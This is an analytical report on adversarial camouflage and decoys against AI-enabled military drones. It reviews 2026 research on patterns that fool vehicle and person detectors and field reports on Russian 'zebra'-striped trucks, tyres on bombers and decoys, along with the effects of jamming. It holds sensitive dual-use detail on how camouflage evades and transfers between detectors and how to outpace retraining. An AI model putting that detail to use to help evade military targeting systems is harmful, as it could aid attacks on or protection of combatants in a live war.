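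In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) from Carnegie Mellon University, Florida State University and the US Army Research Laboratory used image-generating software to change the surfaces of cars in real aerial photographs. One version matched each car to the ground around it, and the other matched it to something common in that type of scene, such as trees in a car park. On 728 test images from New Zealand, the AP50 of the Faster R-CNN detector fell from 0.98 to 0.18 with the first version and to about 0.28 with the second. These drops combine the effect of ordinary blending-in with the effect of tuning the camouflage against the detector.

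The software also produced a different edit for each photograph, but a truck wears the same paint everywhere it goes. Shrestha and colleagues tuned a separate printable decal to each of 24 simulated images, and all 24 decals defeated the targeted segmentation model. A single printable decal designed for all vehicles and heights succeeded in only 42% of the same images. Fang and colleagues did not tune each edit separately, so the comparison isn't exact, but their figures probably overstate what one paint job could do.

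Two further studies put patterns on people. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, tests patterns of irregular polygons in fixed sets of colours, which resemble traditional splinter camouflage. A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into such polygons. The researchers applied the patterns digitally to the clothes of computer-generated people and used the stricter version of AP. YOLOv10 scored 0.70 on people in a random polygon pattern and 0.26 on people in the most effective tuned pattern, which had the same colours. When the researchers pasted similar patterns as patches onto people in ordinary photographs, the score fell at best from 0.45 to 0.39. They did not print the patterns, and the people appeared large and near the centre of the images, unlike people seen from a high-flying drone.

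In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to evade detection by drone cameras. In digital tests, their pattern made Faster R-CNN miss the person in 93% of cases. Four rival patterns made it miss only 3% to 43%, so the detector had no general difficulty finding people. The researchers then printed their pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and filmed a person wearing them outdoors from a drone. This is the only full-size physical test among the 2026 studies, but it included only one person. A graph shows the miss rates for five detectors in this test, but the paper does not give the number of frames.

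### What survives printing and distance

Printing weakened even the most successful vehicle pattern, the design by Lou and colleagues, which removed 96% of YOLOv3's AP50 in simulation and 69% on the toy car. GCAC lost more of its effect, falling from roughly three quarters in simulation to 38% on the toy car. A good result in simulation is therefore weak evidence of how a pattern will rank once printed. Similarly, in the 2021 experiment, patches laid around a car beat roof patches in digital tests on the street scene but did worse on real cars.

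Shrestha and colleagues photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without a printed decal, in 24 pairs. In the 21 pairs that matched the range of heights they had simulated, the detector found the vehicle every time. With so few pairs, the decals' true success rate could still be as high as 13%, and the simulation had predicted 12%, so the test can't show whether printing made the decals weaker. One decal did succeed at a shorter distance, outside the simulated range.

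Fang and colleagues instead projected their patterns onto 3D-printed models, and report a clear drop in the detector's confidence. However, a projected image does not reproduce the effects of paint, dirt or gloss, so this test differs considerably from one on a painted vehicle.

Colour is one reason patterns fail outside the computer. In the Fraunhofer study, replacing a pattern's colours with another palette removed almost all of its advantage over a random pattern, even though every polygon stayed in place. Changing a single colour had a smaller effect, up to about 0.17 AP. A crew with the wrong paints could end up with only ordinary camouflage. Mud and fading might have the same effect, although the study didn't test them.

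Distance also removes the fine detail that many patterns rely on. With the camera almost directly overhead, the decal designed by Shrestha and colleagues defeated one segmentation model on 69% of vehicles from 19 to 30 metres, but on only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, its success rate also fell as the camera moved to the side, from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. An FPV drone approaching a truck low over a field views it from more than 60 degrees off vertical.

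These heights aren't directly comparable with the 1 km at which some Ukrainian systems recognise vehicles, because results depend on the number of pixels on the target. With the simulated camera, a six-metre truck would be about 170 pixels long from 25 metres, 70 from 60 metres and only four from 1 km, so a drone that recognises trucks from 1 km needs a longer lens. If a pattern needs more pixels than the detector does, an approaching drone may find the truck before the pattern starts to work.

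Fang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since a typical car in their photographs was only about 36 pixels long. But they enlarged the images from 112 to 512 pixels across before editing them, so the edited cars could carry finer detail than the original camera would have recorded.

### Detectors the designer never saw

Four of the studies tested whether a pattern tuned against one detector also works on others. In the results below, the score without the tuned pattern comes before the arrow and the score with it comes after.

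| Study and measure | Detector used in the design | Unseen detector most affected | Unseen detector least affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues, AP50 | YOLOv3: 0.53 → 0.02 | YOLOX: 0.74 → 0.03 | DINO: 0.90 → 0.74 |
| Fang and colleagues, AP50 | Faster R-CNN: 0.98 → 0.23 | YOLOv8: 0.95 → 0.19 | ViTDet: 0.98 → 0.34 |
| Yan and colleagues, share of people missed | Faster R-CNN: 93% | Mask R-CNN and FCOS: 96% | YOLOv3: 40% |
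| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, average loss of AP | YOLOv10b: 0.36 | YOLOv10s: 0.51 | YOLOv9e: 0.18 |

All four found substantial transfer, and some unseen detectors did worse than the one the designers had worked with. This supports the earlier point that secrecy gives limited protection, but how well a pattern will transfer is hard to predict. YOLOv9 missed 56% of people when Yan and colleagues designed their clothing against Faster R-CNN, but only 14% when they designed it against YOLOv8, even though YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 belong to the same family.

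In the study by Lou and colleagues, the models most resistant to camouflage were DINO and GLIP, two vision foundation models (large models trained on very broad collections of images). GLIP's AP50 still fell from 0.94 to 0.67. A better detector may be a partial defence, but models of this size are poorly suited to the small computers on cheap drones.

Fang and colleagues also asked chatbots that can read images whether a vehicle was present. The chatbots' accuracy on the aerial images fell from 96% to 11%. These models work very differently from Faster R-CNN, so the result suggests that much of the effect was ordinary camouflage. If so, the pattern would depend less on a particular detector, and retraining might help less because the edited cars really would be harder to see.

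### Whether people notice the patterns

None of the 2026 studies reports how often or how quickly people spot a vehicle or person that has an adversarial pattern. Most drones in Ukraine still have a pilot. A bright pattern that fools the detector but draws the pilot's attention could make a truck less safe, since the pilot can select it by hand and lock on.

Fang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They showed people images made by three methods and asked which best matched the surroundings or the chosen reference object. People preferred the new method in 53% of cases when it matched cars to their immediate surroundings, and in 85% when it matched them to an object from the scene. These preferences don't show whether the cars were hard to spot, because someone can agree that a green car matches the trees and still see at once that it's a car.

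The other claims about human observers have weaker support. Yan and colleagues state that their clothing reduces detection by people, but their evidence is a measure of colour similarity, which rose from 64% to 75% when they tuned the pattern to look natural. The Fraunhofer study describes its tuned patterns as indistinguishable from ordinary polygon patterns to a human observer, but reports no test of this. The claim is plausible, since both patterns consist of the same kinds of shapes in the same colours, but it doesn't mean that an observer would overlook a person wearing either one.

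A natural appearance may help against automatic defences too. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares programs that try to find and neutralise patches before the image reaches the detector, and found natural-looking patches harder to defend against. It attributes this to the overall distribution of the image data, which many of these defences rely on to tell patches from normal scenes. Natural-looking patches differed little from others in the fine, high-contrast texture that earlier work had thought gave patches away.

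### Retraining on the new pattern

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a contest between updates and countermeasures, reported in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. They tuned patches to hide people from YOLOv10, then retrained the detector on images containing those patches. They then tuned new patches against the retrained detector and repeated the cycle until they had five retrained versions. The work was entirely digital and used ordinary photographs, so it shows how such a contest can develop but doesn't provide figures for drones.

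Each retraining made 100 passes through the full COCO training set of more than 100,000 images, with a patch digitally pasted onto about a quarter of the people in them. The researchers added either one or three new patches in each round. They needed no new photographs because they had digital copies of the patches. A drone developer with one clear picture of a flat decal may be able to do the same. A pattern painted around a whole truck is harder to paste convincingly into old images, and none of these experiments measures how many photographs of such a truck a developer would need.

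In the simplest version of the experiment, with one new patch per round, every retrained detector performed better against the first generation of patches than the original did. Retraining lowered AP by at most 0.01 on images without patches. Bayer and colleagues tested the detectors on other patches that they had produced in the same way but left out of the training, so that a detector could not score well by memorising a single patch.

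But the next generation of patches brought much of the problem back, and later patches did more damage on average than the first ones. In the simplest version, plain grey patches reduced AP from 0.59 to 0.52. Across all detectors and generations, tuned patches lowered it by 0.10 more than grey patches did, and by 0.16 more in the worst case.

When Bayer and colleagues retrained a detector each round with three new patches and left out the earlier ones, the retrained detector also did worse against the previous patches than its predecessor had. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set solved this problem, and scores showed a tentative upward trend in later rounds. The researchers still conclude that this kind of retraining is not enough by itself to harden a detector efficiently.

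Drone developers should keep old countermeasures in the training set and expect each update to recover only part of the loss. How they test the update also matters. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of car detectors that have to learn from few aerial images, uses two tests. The attacker designs a roof patch on a publicly available model in the first test and directly against the hardened detector in the second. A model that passes only the first test may still fail soon after an opponent captures a drone running the new version.

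*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* retrains defences on a large collection of patches and includes two types of patch from outside that collection in the evaluation. Without such a check, a developer can't tell whether the model has learned to handle a family of patterns or only the examples it has seen. In the earlier calculation with 20 paint patterns, that difference changed the number of updates needed by a factor of nine.

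### Secret models, thermal cameras, video and combat

All the detectors in these experiments come from public research, and many were trained on the same public photographs, which may be one reason the patterns transfer so well between them. A military model trained on years of blurred analogue drone footage could respond to different features and might be more or less vulnerable, which only someone with a copy of the model could test.

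The vehicle tests also used ordinary cameras, and none measured how the patterns affect thermal images. The Fraunhofer paper cites work from 2022 in which people evaded thermal detectors while moving by wearing clothing made with aerogel, a light insulating material. An opponent who knows that a drone carries both kinds of camera might try to combine camouflage patterns with thermal insulation, but these studies did not test that.

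The studies also don't measure detection across video, because they score each image or frame separately, even when they filmed moving targets. Suppose a pattern makes a detector miss a truck in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent. Over one second of video at 30 frames per second, the chance of at least one detection is about 96%. If the software requires three detections in a row before it starts a track, the chance of starting one in that second is only about 2.5%. The same laboratory result could therefore mean almost no protection or almost complete protection, depending on the software's rule. Real frames are not independent, because a pattern that works from one angle will often work for many frames in a row and then fail when the drone turns.

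Attackers may target trackers as well as detectors. Woo and Lee cite a 2024 study of printed patches that disrupt both detection and the link between one frame and the next. As a defence, they suggest checking whether an object's score changes strangely over consecutive frames, but they didn't test this.

In combat, a pilot may notice a truck that the software has missed, and a drone may fail for reasons unrelated to recognition. A crew also has to obtain the paint, apply it accurately and keep it clean. None of the experiments follows a painted vehicle through weeks of use or records how long a pattern keeps working against a model in service. They can suggest how far a detector's performance might fall after a countermeasure appears, but not how often new countermeasures appear or how quickly they spread between brigades.

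## Field reports: painted trucks, tyres on bombers and decoys

In late May 2026, photographs began to circulate on Telegram and X of a Russian KamAZ truck with black and white stripes across its cab, body and wheels. According to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express covered the truck on 30 May. A day later, www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) identified the stripes' supposed target as the optics of the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine flies against supply trucks far behind the front.

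The Russian army had good reason to try paint, which is quick and cheap to apply. Oko Gora, a group that tracks the war through public footage, counted more than 60 burned trucks on two highways in three weeks of May, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026).

By 1 June a second design had appeared. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described roughly straight zebra stripes and a swirling, leaf-like pattern on KamAZ and Ural trucks. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, suggested a few days later that the swirls might mean the patterns were already evolving. But the dates leave only two days for Ukraine to retrain and install a model and for a Russian unit to notice and repaint. It's more likely that two workshops each painted what they liked, and the swirls may even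 be the older design.

There is also no sign that anyone tuned either pattern against the Hornet's software. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces had captured and dismantled a Hornet by May, but without its software. If so, the painters could at best have tuned the patterns against a stand-in model.

Comparing the trucks with the "dazzle" ships of the First World War, as many reports did, doesn't help much in predicting the result. The ships' bold shapes made it hard for a submarine crew to judge speed and heading, but as Defense Express pointed out, recognition software doesn't rely on those judgements. A detector can correctly box and label a truck without determining which way it is facing.

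### How a Hornet crew finds a truck

The Hornet's maker, Perennial Autonomy, publishes no specifications, so *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) relies on media reports and Russian examinations of wreckage. The drone usually flies below 200 metres along a road. Its software labels the objects it detects on the operator's screen, and the operator decides which one to attack. The cameras can acquire a target at 300 to 500 metres on average, a distance the drone covers in roughly 9 to 18 seconds at cruising speed.

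Okunev (2026) spent several days with a crew from Ukraine's Omega special forces and describes the last step in *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*. The operator gives a "confirm" command and places a cursor over the truck. The software then follows the truck by itself, even if the driver speeds up or swerves.

As with other lock-on systems, paint is unlikely to disturb that last step. It could matter earlier, when the software is searching the road and deciding what to label. Newdick also thinks the Russians had this search phase in mind. But an operator watching the video can notice a truck that the software has missed. RFE/RL says the operator selects an object that AI "may" have flagged, which suggests that the operator can also select unflagged objects.

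How well the paint protects a truck therefore depends on how closely someone is watching. As an invented example, suppose the software flags 80% of plain trucks and 30% of striped ones, as in the earlier shelf-life calculation, and the operator then spots some of the rest.

| Operator | Plain trucks found | Striped trucks found |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the software alone | 80% | 30% |
| Busy, spots 20% of unflagged trucks | 84% | 44% |
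| Attentive, spots 60% of unflagged trucks | 92% | 72% |
| Attentive, and stripes catch the eye (60% of unflagged plain trucks, 90% of unflagged striped ones) | 92% | 93% |

In the last row, the paint makes the detector perform much worse, but the truck is no safer. Newdick makes the same point without numbers, writing that the paint scheme is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera, because it stands out far more than plain green.

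The paint would help most against a drone that nobody is watching, or one whose operator is supervising several at once, which RFE/RL considers possible with the Hornet. Sources disagree on whether Ukraine already flies it that way. Khomenko's *Ukraine's "Hornet" Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* bases its headline on footage that appeared on social media in April 2026, but footage of a dive onto a truck can't establish whether a person or a program picked the truck. Omega's deputy drone commander, call sign Chicago, told Okunev that the Hornet handles detection, guidance and impact in fully automated modes, but the crew in the same article still confirms each target. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. Brave1 has a diplomatic interest in saying so, but the crew's routine supports the claim.

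### Who has judged the paint, and on what basis

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that dazzle paint makes a truck look unlike a model's training data, but that any particular paint job would work only briefly. He said Ukraine would retrain on thousands of images of painted vehicles, Russia would change the pattern, and the cycle would repeat.

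Humphreys predicted that the paint would work only for a short time, until a retrained model was installed. This report calls that interval the update lag. He didn't say how many days it would last, and his own estimate of the images required could make it long, because thousands of useful pictures are hard to collect if only a few dozen trucks have stripes. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contains 300 frames, but they all show one truck from nearly the same angle. Developers could instead put stripes on computer models of trucks, and Newdick notes that simulated training can be fast. A short lag is therefore possible, but nothing Humphreys said shows that Ukraine achieved one.

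He has a professional stake, and his laboratory's website publicised both this interview and a later one with The Economist. In the later interview, given in July, more than a month after the first photographs, he said that an AI might not recognise a zebra-striped truck because such trucks were unlikely to appear in training data (Radionavigation Lab, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, 2026). His explanation is sound for a model that nobody has updated, but it would no longer have applied to the Hornet's model if Ukraine had retrained it in June.

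Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, was more definite, telling RFE/RL that patterns missing from the training images would "certainly" affect the detector. He suggested that the software would look for cues such as forest green paint and the "Z" that Russian troops put on their vehicles. That is a reasonable guess about how someone might train such a model, but neither he nor Humphreys claimed to have seen the Hornet's model.

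A Brave1 spokesperson told RFE/RL that Russia kept testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was "continuously adapting", but declined to give specifics. Brave1 presumably knows more and has reasons to keep quiet. It also promotes Ukrainian military technology, so it would want to sound ahead of the Russians whether or not it was. "Adapting" could mean retraining the model, lowering its confidence threshold or simply telling operators to look out for zebra-striped vehicles. The Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) later presented the spokesperson's vague remark as confirmation from Ukrainian forces that they were adapting, although Brave1 does not speak for the armed forces.

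On 3 June Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands Ukraine's 422nd drone regiment, told Army TV that the paint would not hinder strikes. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). An officer on army television has good reason to say this. He was also making a prediction, since he spoke only four days after Defense Express first covered the truck, when his regiment was unlikely to have met many striped ones. He may well be right about drones with an attentive pilot, but he gave no figures and didn't say whether he meant drones that find their own targets.

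Some of the harshest criticism came from the Russian side. Charter 97 quotes three pro-war Telegram channels that doubted the stripes would work. One said they were unlikely to affect current algorithms, but that only practice would tell. Another pointed out that they were useless against a manually controlled drone. The third, Two Majors, joked that they would help only a KamAZ driving in a herd of zebras. These writers want Russia to win and have nothing obvious to gain by mocking its camouflage, so they probably meant what they wrote, though they may not have known any more than anyone else.

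Two Majors did at least test the camouflage by showing the truck to three AI products, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, which identified the truck and pointed out the camouflage. But these are very large general models, and the Hornet's software has to run on a small computer in a drone. A truck is also easier to identify in a published photograph than in a frame from a moving drone a few hundred metres away. Fang and colleagues found that chatbots often missed camouflaged cars in aerial photographs, so success with one picture is a poor guide even to how a chatbot would do with others.

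The most informed witness may be Malina, one of the Hornet operators whom Okunev interviewed for his article of 16 July. Malina had flown against Russian supply roads for months and knew about the stripes. "I won't say too much," Malina said, "but we welcome their painting efforts". Malina might have said this because the paint did nothing, because it made trucks easier for the crew to spot, or because the developers had trained the model to look for it. It's also possible that the paint worked and Malina wanted the Russians to doubt that it did.

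Chicago told Okunev that his side adapts its tactics, updates its software and gets around jamming. He didn't say that anyone had retrained a model on striped trucks. As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have published a hit rate for striped trucks or confirmed retraining a model on them.

### What would settle it

Okunev reports that the Hornet raised the frequency of successful strikes tenfold in some areas. On Russian air defences, Malina pointed to the crew's strike statistics. NV withheld the numbers for security reasons, but they would have covered all trucks together, striped or not. Chicago attributes the rise partly to better tactics, more experienced crews and faster decisions. A unit could destroy more trucks every month while missing most of the striped ones, if few trucks were striped.

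Nobody has published how many painted trucks there are. If one truck in a hundred carried the paint and it worked as well as in the table's first row, the software's average recognition rate would fall from 80% to 79.5%, which no commander would notice. Kolesnyk could then be right that the paint made no difference to his operations, and Humphreys could also be right that it confused the classifier.

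Wrecks are hard to interpret for the same reason. A burned striped truck shows that the paint doesn't give complete protection, but it doesn't show how the drone found the truck. An absence of striped wrecks is also weak evidence that the paint works. Suppose someone collected pictures of 60 burned trucks, about the number Oko Gora counted in May, and stripes gave no protection. If 5% of the trucks on the road had stripes, the chance that none of the 60 wrecks would be striped is about 5%. If only 1% had them, it is about 55%. An analyst who doesn't know the share of striped trucks on the road can't tell whether the paint works or is just rare.

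A lower loss rate among striped trucks wouldn't prove that the stripes work either, because a unit that paints its trucks may also hang nets, drive at night or travel with protection from the mobile air-defence groups that Malina mentioned.

An analyst could answer the question far more directly from the Hornet's recordings. If the video shows when the software labelled each truck and when the operator moved the cursor, the analyst could compare plain and striped trucks on the same road in the same week. A few dozen striped trucks would be enough to reveal a large drop in recognition. Whoever holds the recordings has good reason not to publish the result, whatever it is.

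### Heat, and paint as a giveaway

Several commentators expected the paint to fail against thermal cameras, which mostly ignore colour. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that dazzle paint would offer very little protection if thermal imaging were the main method of detection. Her comments appear in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), which Modern Ghana republished from France 24. Khomenko reports the same argument from Defense Express.

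It applies less well to the Hornet than to drones in general. According to Shumlianskyi, the wreckage contained two daytime cameras, one facing forward and one down. Russian reports of a thermal camera began only in early spring 2026 and described it as experimental. If most Hornets that summer still had only daytime cameras, the stripes were at least visible to them.

Nick Reynolds, a land-warfare researcher at the London think tank RUSI, told France 24 that the result would also depend on how a drone combines the images from its cameras and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. None of the photographs could show the paint's effect on the heat signature, which would have to be measured on a painted truck with a thermal camera.

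Another objection is that conspicuous paint could help the detector once developers had enough pictures of it. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra truck, as Newdick notes, so a drone could learn to look for the pattern and treat anything carrying it as hostile. The stripes might also help developers who struggle to separate military trucks from civilian ones, because a farmer might own an ordinary green lorry but has no reason to paint it like this.

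Marijan warned that a model trained too hard on one pattern might flag things that merely resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. This matters because Hornets look for targets on roads that, RFE/RL notes, civilian and military vehicles share. De Cubber similarly said that nobody would want a model trained on military buses to label school buses as military. The risk depends on how developers use the stripes. A delivery van with a bold logo is in danger if stripes alone are enough to raise the model's score, but fairly safe if they only stop the model from rejecting a truck that otherwise looks military.

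Russia could also use the stripes, originally camouflage, to make decoys. Once it suspected that drones were targeting stripes, it could paint them on wrecks or cheap scrap vehicles and leave these beside the road. The crews would need to know only that the software had changed.

Newdick also raises the possibility that, because patterns are practically unlimited, programmers might spend many hours teaching a model to handle one and gain little when the next arrives. Whether that happens depends on how well each update generalises, which the laboratory experiments left uncertain. Marijan sees forcing the other side to adapt and waste resources as part of the point in a war of attrition. By that standard, a little paint could be worth using even if it never protected a truck.

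### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, observers saw car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers and strike aircraft. A satellite image from 28 August shows a Tu-95MS bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage. The War Zone, the outlet Newdick writes for, suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones with image-matching seekers.

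An image-matching seeker compares its camera image with a stored picture of the target and steers toward the best match. Tyres could disrupt either a seeker or a detector by breaking up the smooth outline of a wing. A planner could load a newer picture that includes the tyres into the seeker, provided the tyres stayed in place, but a detector would need retraining.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" in a discussion of AI models and data. She said that with tyres on top of the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

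Newdick treats this as confirmation of The War Zone's theory, though the outlet has an obvious interest in seeing it confirmed. Moore was well placed to know how models behave, and "a lot of" models suggests that somebody had tried several. Her remark is stronger public evidence of a countermeasure affecting recognition software than anything said about the trucks. But she doesn't say which models had trouble, how often they failed or whether any of them flew on a weapon. Her remark also doesn't establish what the Russians intended or whether a Ukrainian missile ever missed a bomber because of tyres. Moore was also making a case about the data that military AI needs, and the tyres were a vivid example for it.

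Later strikes don't establish whether the tyres work. On 28 August 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukrainian forces had hit a Tu-95MS at Engels-2, the base in the 2023 image. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 28, 2026* reported that satellite pictures appeared to show damage to the aircraft's right wing. The hit would be evidence against the tyres only if the aircraft was carrying them and the weapon was using a camera to find it. A weapon flying to fixed coordinates would hit the same spot with or without tyres.

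Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on the ground at its bases, according to RFE/RL, in the hope of drawing missiles onto empty concrete. These outlines are decoys, unlike the tyres, which are supposed to disguise real aircraft.

### Decoys that deceived people

Decoys have been used for much longer than anti-AI paint, mostly against human observers. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, for example, Yugoslav forces set out dummy equipment such as logs on old truck wheels, made to look like guns. In September 1999 NATO reported successful strikes on 93 tanks. The following May, John Barry and Evan Thomas reported in *Newsweek* that US Air Force investigators on the ground had verified only 14 destroyed tanks. NATO and the Pentagon disputed that account.

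The two figures measured different things, so the difference between them is not the number of decoys hit. NATO counted 93 strikes that it judged successful, while investigators counted only the 14 tanks they could confirm as destroyed. Decoys surely explain some of the gap, but Yugoslav crews could also have towed away or repaired some damaged tanks, and pilots could have missed or hit an ordinary lorry. The decoys deceived human pilots and analysts, who were often looking from above 15,000 feet.

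The chain of events is clearer for the wooden replicas of HIMARS, the US-supplied truck-mounted rocket launcher, that Ukrainian units built in 2022. Russian drones filmed the replicas and passed their locations to warships in the Black Sea, which fired cruise missiles at them. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that the replicas had drawn at least 10 Kalibr missiles within a few weeks, according to Army Recognition's *Ukrainian army reactivates World War 2 trick to deceive Russian drones*.

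The official had an interest in telling the world that Russia was wasting expensive missiles, but US statements give the account some support. A US diplomat remarked that Russia claimed to have disabled more HIMARS than the United States had sent, and the Pentagon said that all 16 still worked. So the Russian claims were false, but it is harder to say whether they came from strikes on wooden decoys, wishful thinking or propaganda.

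The ten missiles are evidence that decoys can fool a reconnaissance system run by people. In Army Recognition's account, the drones supplied pictures and positions, and nothing suggests that recognition software identified the targets. A Ukrainian officer told the Post that when drones see the wooden targets, "they think it's some kind of VIP target", which is misleading because it implies that the drones identified them.

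The same goes for Ukraine's decoys of the Patriot air-defence system. Two US Army air-defence officers, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, describe them in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Builders make the decoys from painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment. They only have to look right on low-resolution video, because jamming and air defences have pushed both armies toward cheap, expendable reconnaissance drones. A team stays nearby to move the fake radar and launchers around, and after a strike people tend to the wreckage as if it were real equipment. The decoy succeeds if it delays the Russians until the real battery has fired or moved.

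Alexander and Burlison cite Russian claims as proof that Ukraine's decoys worked. By May 2025 Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later that year as many as five more. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still defending itself with them. If every claim meant a whole battery, at least three of the ten must be false. But a battery has a radar and several launchers, so officials who counted each damaged launcher as a "system" could reach ten even if Russia never hit a decoy. The two officers want the US Army to buy decoys and let junior commanders use them, so they naturally favour the explanation that credits decoys, though Alexander has some direct knowledge from his deployment in support of Ukraine.

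They also argue that weapons with automatic recognition increase the need for "good enough" decoys. This seems plausible, since the models discussed earlier often accepted objects that resembled a known class. But all their examples involve Russian analysts watching video, and they don't describe any weapon whose software targeted a fake Patriot by itself.

### Decoy drones and a payload nobody can see

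In late 2022 Russian planners began what they called Operation False Target, mixing armed Shahed attack drones with unarmed decoys that sometimes carried only rags or foam. AP's *Operation False Target* reports that by November 2024 the factory was making about 40 unarmed drones and about 10 armed ones a day, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the programme. That person and the Ukrainian electronics expert Serhii Beskrestnov both said decoys made up more than half of the drones flying at Ukraine.

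Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat told AP that each drone is "just a point on the radar" to the defenders. Some decoys carry a silver-painted foam ball that makes them look larger to radar. A soldier who had shot down about a dozen drones said his unit learned what was inside a drone only after bringing it down. Ukrainian forces shoot even though they know most of the swarm may be harmless, because they can't risk letting an armed drone through.

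AP mentions no image-recognition model, and one probably wouldn't help much. The interceptor module described earlier finds a Shahed in a thermal image. If the decoy has the same airframe and engine, a detector that labels it "Shahed" has classified its shape correctly. The foam inside doesn't change the image, so retraining on such images couldn't teach the model to tell the two apart. Some of the unarmed drones are cruder, and a detector might learn to separate those until the factory improved them.

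A decoy of this kind can help Russia even when the defender is right to shoot it down. According to AP, the Russian newspaper Izvestia explained that the aim is to make Ukraine use up ammunition. At least one decoy also carried a live camera that relayed the positions of air defences to Russia in its last moments.

### Whether software sees through decoys better than people

In its summary, CSIS suggests that software generally detects decoys that deceive people. None of the cases above tests this claim, because people and a model never judged the same decoy. If the claim were true, these decoys would be losing their value as armies hand recognition over to machines.

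CSIS's reason is that software doesn't tire and picks up subtle distinctions that human observers might miss. This is believable when the observer is an analyst at the end of a long shift with a dozen video feeds to watch. A model can also learn the flaws of a particular decoy if developers have photographed it often enough. But the frequent retraining that CSIS describes suggests that an older model doesn't reliably counter new decoys.

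Decoys also come first on the CSIS list of unsolved problems. The optimistic claim may describe what AI can do at its best, and the list may describe what crews run into. CSIS reports no trial with decoys that would show how often each applies. The manufacturers it interviewed know the systems well, but they want armies to buy them.

Some of the advantage that people credit to software may come from the sensor. CSIS describes a Skydio reconnaissance drone whose thermal camera lets operators judge whether a vehicle has been running recently or is abandoned. Its images would help a person as well as a model recognise a cold inflatable tank as a decoy. But people can also use context that a detector never receives. Alexander and Burlison's article opens with an apparently illustrative scene in which Russian bloggers rewatch a strike video and realise that the "Patriot" had wooden missiles, the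 wrong generator and a crewman calmly driving a tow truck up to the wreck. A detector that scores one frame at a time could not use the driver's behaviour as evidence.

A fair test would mix real launchers with decoys, film them from the same height at the same resolution, and show the footage to trained analysts and to the model. It would then compare how many decoys the analysts and the model each mistook for launchers when both correctly identified the same share of the real ones. Without that last condition, a model could score well on decoys by rejecting nearly everything.

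## Trials and field reports: jamming and spoofing

Jamming can cut off the pilot who would correct a detector's mistakes, though it doesn't change the image the detector scores. A piloted drone's radio carries commands one way and video the other, and either link can fail alone. If only the command link fails, the pilot may see the drone chasing a decoy but be unable to redirect it. Losing only the video leaves the pilot able to send commands but unable to see what needs correcting.

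A unit that can jam a drone's video link can gain more from painting its trucks than a unit that can't, even though jamming has no effect on the recognition model. In the invented Hornet figures given earlier, the software alone flagged 80% of plain trucks and 30% of striped ones, and an attentive operator raised those shares to 92% and 72%. With the operator watching, the stripes lowered the share of trucks found by 20 percentage points. If jamming cuts the video before the search starts and the drone continues alone, they lower it by 50 points.

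Jamming does less harm when it starts after lock-on, but it still cuts off a pilot who could have helped. A Ukrainian serviceman with the call sign Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that a gust near the ground can carry a drone off course, and that the algorithm cannot decide to make a second pass.

### Video that never comes back

Jamming can also delay the next version of the model by blocking video that developers could train on. An attack drone destroys itself, so the only video left is what reached the ground. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, NORDA Dynamics trains its models partly on combat telemetry, flight logs and sensor recordings, and adds simulated electronic-warfare attacks. Simulation can supply examples of jamming, but not of a paint scheme the developers have never seen.

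Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers need 160 clips of a new paint scheme, drones encounter it ten times a day, and 80% of those flights send back usable video. Collecting the clips takes 20 days. If retraining and installation take another 8, the update lag is 28 days. If jamming halves the share of flights that send back video, collection takes 40 days and the lag grows to 48. If a new countermeasure appears every 56 days, average recognition by the earlier formula is 0.55 with the 28-day lag and 0.37 with the 48-day lag.

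Jamming also biases the footage that developers receive. The portable jammers CSIS described protect valuable objects at close range, so developers lose the closest views of the vehicles the Russians most want to keep. The remaining footage will contain too many distant, unprotected trucks.

Jamming is more likely to delay the discovery of a countermeasure than to prevent it, because developers have other sources of information. The striped KamAZ became known through photographs on Telegram, and a reconnaissance drone outside the jammer's range can film an attack.

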